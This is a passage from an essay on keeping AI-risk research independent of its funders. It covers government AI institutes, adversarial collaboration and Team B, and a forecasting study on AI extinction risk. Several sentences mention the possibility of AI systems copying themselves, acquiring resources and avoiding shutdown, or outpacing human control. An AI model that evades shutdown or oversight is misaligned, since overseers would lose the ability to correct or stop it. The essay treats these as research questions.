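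The project has widened the range of methods in the field more than the range of problems. Its subjects include complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography, and OpenAI itself argues that outsiders should pursue ideas that do not fit any one company's plans. But the government and the companies both want methods that would make powerful AI safe to use, so they do not counterbalance each other as carmakers and their regulator sometimes do at the Health Effects Institute. A researcher who wanted to show that no such method will be ready in time would risk displeasing nearly every backer.

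### The American center changes direction

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute under President Joe Biden, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In June 2025, five months after Donald Trump returned to office, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to develop guidelines on security and to help industry write voluntary standards.

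NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the new purpose. The center takes part in the network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and it will continue to advocate for American interests there. The network consists of government bodies from ten countries, including Britain's institute. The network was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but it has also dropped the word "safety".

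Much of the technical work continued under the new name. The center drafted advice on running automated tests of AI models, which the old institute could also have done. The biggest changes were to the work's purpose and whose interests it was supposed to serve. Lutnick could change both without a vote because no law defined the center's job. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would establish the center in law and authorize its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The next month the center's director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026)).

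Britain's institute has been more stable. It has worked under three prime ministers from two parties and received more money from the latest. One case from each country is not enough to explain the difference. The two British parties happened to agree about AI testing, and without that agreement the institute might have fared no better than the American one.

### Findings that a minister would dislike

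On November 29, 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it stressed that it was highly uncertain about this. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), it also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. Few AI companies would have chosen those words, so the letter is some evidence that the institute can contradict the industry, including companies that pay into its Alignment Project.

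The letter was welcome to the prime minister. Burnham quoted it to a parliamentary committee the next day, while calling for an international agreement on AI, and his office published it. The letter also criticized no company by name. A better test would be a report that embarrassed Burnham, such as one showing that a model his biosecurity laboratory relied on was easy to misuse.

In September 2025 the American center criticized a Chinese company, reporting that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American models and were less secure. The finding may be accurate, but it was also what the Secretary of Commerce would have hoped to hear. There is no clear public example of either institute issuing a finding that its own ministers had reason to suppress. The Office of Technology Assessment did contradict a president on one of his favorite programs, and it kept its director and its budget. However,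 it answered to Congress, and half of its board came from the party that opposed the president.

### Protecting a public funder

Neither AI institute has the legal protections that the old congressional office had:

| | Office of Technology Assessment | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis in law | Its own act, from 1972 | None of its own | None yet |
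| In charge | Twelve legislators, half from each party | Ministers | Secretary of Commerce |
| Access to information | Agencies had to supply it, and the board could issue subpoenas | No legal power over companies | No legal power of its own |
| Right to publish | In the act, with exceptions | None in law | None in law |

A fixed term for the director would help if it ran past the next election and the government could end it early only for misconduct. The congressional office's director had a six-year term, but the board could end it early even without misconduct. The board never seems to have abused this power, but a single minister might be more tempted to do so than an evenly divided board was.

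Multi-year budgets would address the weakness that closed the office, its need to ask for money every year. If each budget vote carried a 5 percent chance of closure, the chance of closure over 20 years would be 64 percent with annual votes and 19 percent with a vote every five years. The second figure is probably too low, because a determined majority could wait for the next vote or change the law. Congress can also take back money it has already approved, as it did with $0.7 million of the office's 1995 budget. An endowment would be safer, but replacing $22 million a year at a 4 percent return would take $550 million.

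Peer review keeps ministers from choosing which applicants receive grants, but it does less to limit their influence over the choice of subject, because reviewers can only judge the proposals that a call for applications attracts. A public funder could therefore reserve part of its money for proposals on any risk from AI, much as the University of Rochester reserved 23 percent of the Center for Naval Analyses' budget for research the center chose itself. It could also recruit some reviewers from outside the small group of people who already advise companies and philanthropists.

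A legal right to publish would need a deadline, because a minister who can't forbid a report could still delay it until it no longer matters. The law might give the government 60 days to ask that specific passages stay secret for security reasons, and let someone other than the minister decide. Companies could make the same request for trade secrets. For a testing institute, the right to publish is of little use without a right of access, because companies could avoid unwelcome findings by refusing the test.

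The objection to all this is that elected governments are supposed to control public money. An institute that no minister can redirect might spend years on questions that no longer matter, and the Office of Technology Assessment was fairly criticized for being slow. Voters should be able to change how a government spends on AI, but they can do that if the legislature publicly sets the total budget and broad purpose every few years. Ministers don't need the power to dismiss a director over one report or delay its publication until after an election.

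## Opponents studying one question together: Team B and the AI risk forecasters

Laws can protect an institute's director and its right to publish, but they can't stop researchers from designing a study that will probably give the answer they expect. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design the study together. This doesn't change who pays for the research, but each researcher has to work with someone who would be glad to prove them wrong.

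### Committing before the results

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named the method "adversarial collaboration". In a lecture of that title for the website Edge, he traces it to experiments he ran decades earlier with his wife, Anne Treisman. They disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. Kahneman would design an experiment and get Treisman to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. He would get that result, and within minutes she would explain why it fitted her theory after all. When she designed a test of his view, he did the same. Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit", because people become much cleverer at explaining a result once they know what it is.

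The method therefore makes opponents commit themselves in advance. The Adversarial Collaboration Project of Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock, two psychologists who promote the method, asks them to do three things:

1. Describe each other's positions in a way that each side considers fair.
2. Design a test together that both sides consider fair and agree beforehand could change their minds.
3. Publish the results jointly, whichever side they favor.

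Kahneman's own protocol came out of a sometimes unpleasant project with a critic, Ralph Hertwig. It recommends an arbiter whom both sides trust, who records their predictions and keeps the data. If one side refuses to cooperate at the end, the arbiter can publish with the other. Each side may also propose a second experiment, since people who dislike a result usually find fault with the experiment that produced it.

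Isch, Tetlock and Clark questioned 29 researchers from 13 of these projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025). Most had found the work harder than usual, most thought it was better than their other research, and nobody thought it was worse. About a third said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, a quarter said nobody had, and the rest gave more complicated answers. Nobody said the results had favored the other side. These opinions probably make the method look better than it is, because everyone who replied had finished a project or nearly finished one.

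Kahneman expected few participants to change their minds, but he thought the method worked anyway, because other scientists could see which theory needed more and more excuses. But the method can be very slow. He and Gary Klein, who admired expert intuition much more than he did, took six or seven years to write one paper.

### What an opponent can correct

Kahneman believed that researchers, without fully realizing it, choose experiments likely to support their view. Registering the outcome measure in advance doesn't prevent this, since a researcher can register a slanted test. *Keep your enemies close* (Clark, Costello and colleagues, 2022) argues that scholars can likewise choose definitions so that no result would count against their theory. An opponent has good reason to object to such tests and definitions.

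This approach might have helped with the heart drugs. If a drug company had paid Joel Morganroth and Bernard Lown to run one trial together, Lown would surely have insisted on counting deaths instead of irregular heartbeats. He would also have objected to a conclusion that made the results sound better than they were. An agreement to publish jointly would have made it harder for the company to suppress the results, unless its contract let it veto publication.

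But the company would still have chosen the question and the people. It could have paid for a study of which drug best suppressed irregular beats, and found two cardiologists who disagreed about that but both assumed that the beats were what mattered. Similarly, the Templeton Foundation is spending $20 million on five large adversarial collaborations about consciousness. Neutral laboratories collect the data, which is an excellent safeguard, but the theorists are arguing about consciousness because Templeton wanted to fund research on it.

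The need to agree can also push a study toward a less important question. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from another adversarial collaboration on consciousness, warns that when every theory must make a prediction, researchers may settle for a test that isn't central to any of them.

An opponent is also a weaker check if both sides depend on the same sponsor. Two evaluators might disagree strongly about how dangerous a company's model is, yet both hesitate to publish a finding that could lead the company to deny them access to its next one.

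### Team B

In 1976 the US government set opponents against each other without most of these rules. The intelligence agencies produced a secret annual estimate of Soviet nuclear strength, which could affect tens of billions of dollars in defense spending. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of business executives, retired officers and former officials, thought the estimates were too mild.

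The board had some reason to think so. In 1964 the agencies had predicted that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, and it had 1,371, according to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history on the CIA's website. In 1975 the board proposed that outsiders analyze the same evidence as the agencies. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

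Two of the three outside teams studied technical questions: Soviet air defenses and the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B", studied Soviet strategic aims. Its leader was Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia and a critic of détente, the policy of easing tensions with the Soviet Union.

Accounts differ on who picked the members. In *Team B* (1986), Pipes writes that Bush appointed him and that he chose everyone else, subject to approval. But the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) states that members of the advisory board took an active part in selecting the three teams. Pipes's team included former Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Nitze, retired general Daniel Graham, who had run the Pentagon's intelligence agency, and Thomas Wolfe of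 RAND. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* quotes Paul Warnke, an arms control official, as saying that the team's members had all "made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm".

Before he began, Pipes asked CIA officials whether his team should judge between different views or argue for one. They told him to make the strongest case he could if he disagreed with the official estimate. At the team's first meeting, he handed out a letter from a member of the advisory board explaining the purpose of the exercise, according to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). So the team took its purpose from a board that already believed the estimates erred in a particular direction.

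The two sides worked separately for two months, exchanged drafts and met on November 5. The CIA sent junior analysts, some barely out of graduate school, to face generals and professors. As Pipes tells it, one of them could not answer a question and sat with his mouth open.

Team B concluded that Soviet leaders saw nuclear weapons as a means of winning a war, while many Americans saw them only as a way to deter an attack. It warned that within ten years Soviet leaders might expect to be strong enough to challenge the West directly.

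Garthoff, writing after the Soviet collapse, judges that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. Team B also predicted a mobile missile defense that never appeared. It saw no sign that the civilian economy was holding back the military, although Soviet leaders had just cut the rate of military spending and would not raise it for nine years. When American intelligence found no evidence of a new Soviet method of detecting submarines, Team B treated the lack of evidence as ominous.

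### The case for a one-sided team

The Senate committee considered bringing in outside experts legitimate, but thought the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan disagreed in a statement printed with the committee's report. He argued that the point was to find out why earlier estimates had been too mild, so it made sense to choose people who had thought they were. A Team B set up in 1962 might have consisted of people who had doubted the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles. They would have had a strong case, because in December 1957 the agencies had predicted up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, and there were four.

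This is a good argument for challenging an official view, but it also shows the weakness of a one-sided challenge. Skeptics would have corrected the missile gap estimate, while the hawks of 1976 mostly added new errors. Nobody could be sure beforehand which way the official estimate was wrong, and a government that knew would have had little need for the team.

Another senator, Malcolm Wallop, complained that the committee had judged the procedure without asking which side was right about the Soviet Union. Pipes objected that his critics attacked his team's motives instead of its facts. Both had a point, since a claim can be true whatever the motives of the person making it. But the team's report was secret and nobody could know what Soviet leaders were thinking, so outsiders' best evidence included how the government had chosen the team. Pipes used the same kind of evidence against the Senate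 inquiry, pointing out that a man who had recently retired from the CIA wrote the first draft of its report.

Team B still has admirers. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted parts of Team B's report and argued that some of the habits the report criticized, such as viewing each Soviet weapons program in isolation, still distort American assessments of adversaries. Pipes thought the official estimates improved greatly after 1976, but Garthoff found that Team B had little direct effect on them.

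Team B was not an adversarial collaboration. The two sides did not agree on the question, and they had no joint test, arbiter or report. Bush and the advisory board had wanted alternative estimates for 1976, but Pipes's team spent much of its time on the CIA's past mistakes and ignored a request to avoid "recriminations". The public learned about the dispute from leaks. The Senate committee found that the technical teams, which had narrower questions, had more give-and-take with the agencies and made a clearly constructive contribution.

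Pipes's team and the CIA could have agreed on at least a few tests. For example, each could have written down how many Backfire bombers it expected by 1984 and what number would make it reconsider its view of Soviet aims. They would have had to wait eight years for the answer, and nobody could have determined what Soviet leaders wanted from the count of one type of bomber, but by the mid-1980s officials would have known whose judgment to trust a little more.

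Garthoff thinks the official estimates of the period also generally overstated the threat, so even a fair contest could have missed this. He suggests the government needed a more imaginative "Team C".

### Twenty-two people argue about extinction

Tetlock, one of the main advocates of adversarial collaboration, helped apply it to AI in 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. The participants spent eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts, and arguing online and on video calls. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of predicting events.

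The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. These are the median answers:

| | Skeptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI will outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
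| Chance that AI will do humanity severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The skeptics hardly changed their estimates. The concerned group's median fell by five percentage points, though the skeptics' arguments may not have been the reason. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

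Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the disagreement. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as humans did on most continents. Both groups expected very capable AI this century. They were not far apart on whether it would eventually do serious harm, and disagreed mainly about how soon.

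### Questions that would have changed their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their beliefs, usually by 2030. Suppose *U* is a catastrophe and *C* is a particular answer to one of these questions. A person's beliefs are consistent if

P(*U*) = P(*C*) × P(*U* | *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*U* | not *C*).

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person who puts the risk at 25 percent and sees a 20 percent chance of some reassuring event. The person's estimate falls to 6.2 percent if the event happens and rises to 29.7 percent if it doesn't. The equation also shows that minds change slowly because an answer can move people less the more strongly they expect it.

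One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics would worry more if this happened, and the concerned group would worry less if it did not. The answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent. Halving the gap would take 13 equally good questions, if each closed the same share of what remained.

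Such questions are hard to find because the two groups were uncertain about different things. The concerned group mostly wanted to know whether alignment research would succeed, while the skeptics cared more about lethal new technologies and whether AI systems would try to seize power. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's near-term economic effects. But members of both said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds, which suggests that social circles, as well as arguments, influence these beliefs.

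By Kahneman's standards this was only part of an adversarial collaboration. The participants understood each other's views and stated in numbers what would change their own. But they had no decisive test to run that spring, and the institute's researchers wrote the report, in which the participants are anonymous. An anonymous forecaster can quietly forget a promise to reconsider. (The journal version, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, mentions the "limits of adversarial collaboration" in its subtitle.)

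### The forecasts in late 2026

The METR question remains open for another three years, but METR's pilot study of agents inside four AI companies and the attack on Hugging Face are stronger evidence for "yes" than anything available in 2023. Neither clearly meets the condition, because it includes avoiding shutdown. Still, the skeptics had said that real demonstrations would sway them more than theory, and the institute could ask the same 22 people whether these two cases have changed their views.

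The 2023 study followed a larger tournament that the institute held in 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters also failed to persuade each other. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress. The superforecasters had given a 9.7 percent chance to benchmark results that AI systems then achieved.

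This counts against the skeptics' assumption that the world changes slowly, at least where AI is concerned. It doesn't show that the concerned group's 20 percent was right. In the 2023 study, progress in many AI capabilities did not seem to be a strong crux, so both groups could have expected faster progress and still disagreed about extinction. The two groups also made the same mistake, as opponents had with the Soviet estimates, and neither had much reason to challenge a forecast they shared.

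### Open Philanthropy's role

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid for the 2023 study and had already spent heavily on the assumption that the danger was real. Its staff helped find the concerned participants, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky commented on the report.

The money probably didn't slant the forecasts much. Participants gave their own numbers, and the main finding offered little support for a donor's worries about AI. People with strong forecasting records spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and still put the risk near one in a thousand. The institute published this result prominently.

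Open Philanthropy's influence is easier to see in the choice of participants and question. The concerned participants came through its staff and the wider effective altruism community, so their 20 percent estimate is the view of one network and can't represent AI experts in general. The study also compared people who disagreed about extinction, which left no side for someone who thinks the worst danger is biased software or the power of AI companies. A later study could reduce this influence by letting the donor's critics nominate some participants and propose some questions.

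### Joint work since 2025

The best-known attempt since then followed two rival accounts of AI's future, both published in April 2025. *AI 2027* describes AI radically transforming the world within about a decade, while *AI as Normal Technology* forecasts gradual change, as with earlier inventions. That November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), a group drawn from both sides, published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems on its own, and that governments should require transparency and independent audits.

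This statement meets two of the method's requirements, because the opponents described their positions together and published under their own names. It lacks an agreed test whose result could change their minds. It most resembles the joint article Kahneman wrote with two critics whose attack had infuriated him, which replaced an exchange of insults with a list of where they agreed and disagreed. Such a statement is useful for policy, because lawmakers who hear that both camps want independent audits don't have to decide who is right about 2027. But it can't correct a slanted study, because the opponents did no research for it.

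Other exchanges are further from the definition. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies for the *AI 2027* side and disputes six of its opponents' claims. It mentions several debates between members of the two camps and thanks the other side for taking part. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have tried to explain why a middle ground is so hard to find, and observe that people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) proposes goals that might make polarized arguments about advanced AI more productive, but it is RAND's own analysis and not a study by opponents.

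The two camps could fairly easily go further. One of the six disputed claims is that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy even after it exists. Both sides could choose a few occupations and agree on how to measure the share of work that AI does without human review. Each side could then publish a forecast for 2028 and the figure that would make it reconsider, and a neutral group could collect the data. The funder should have no stake in the answer, which would rule out the AI companies and anyone with a large investment in them.
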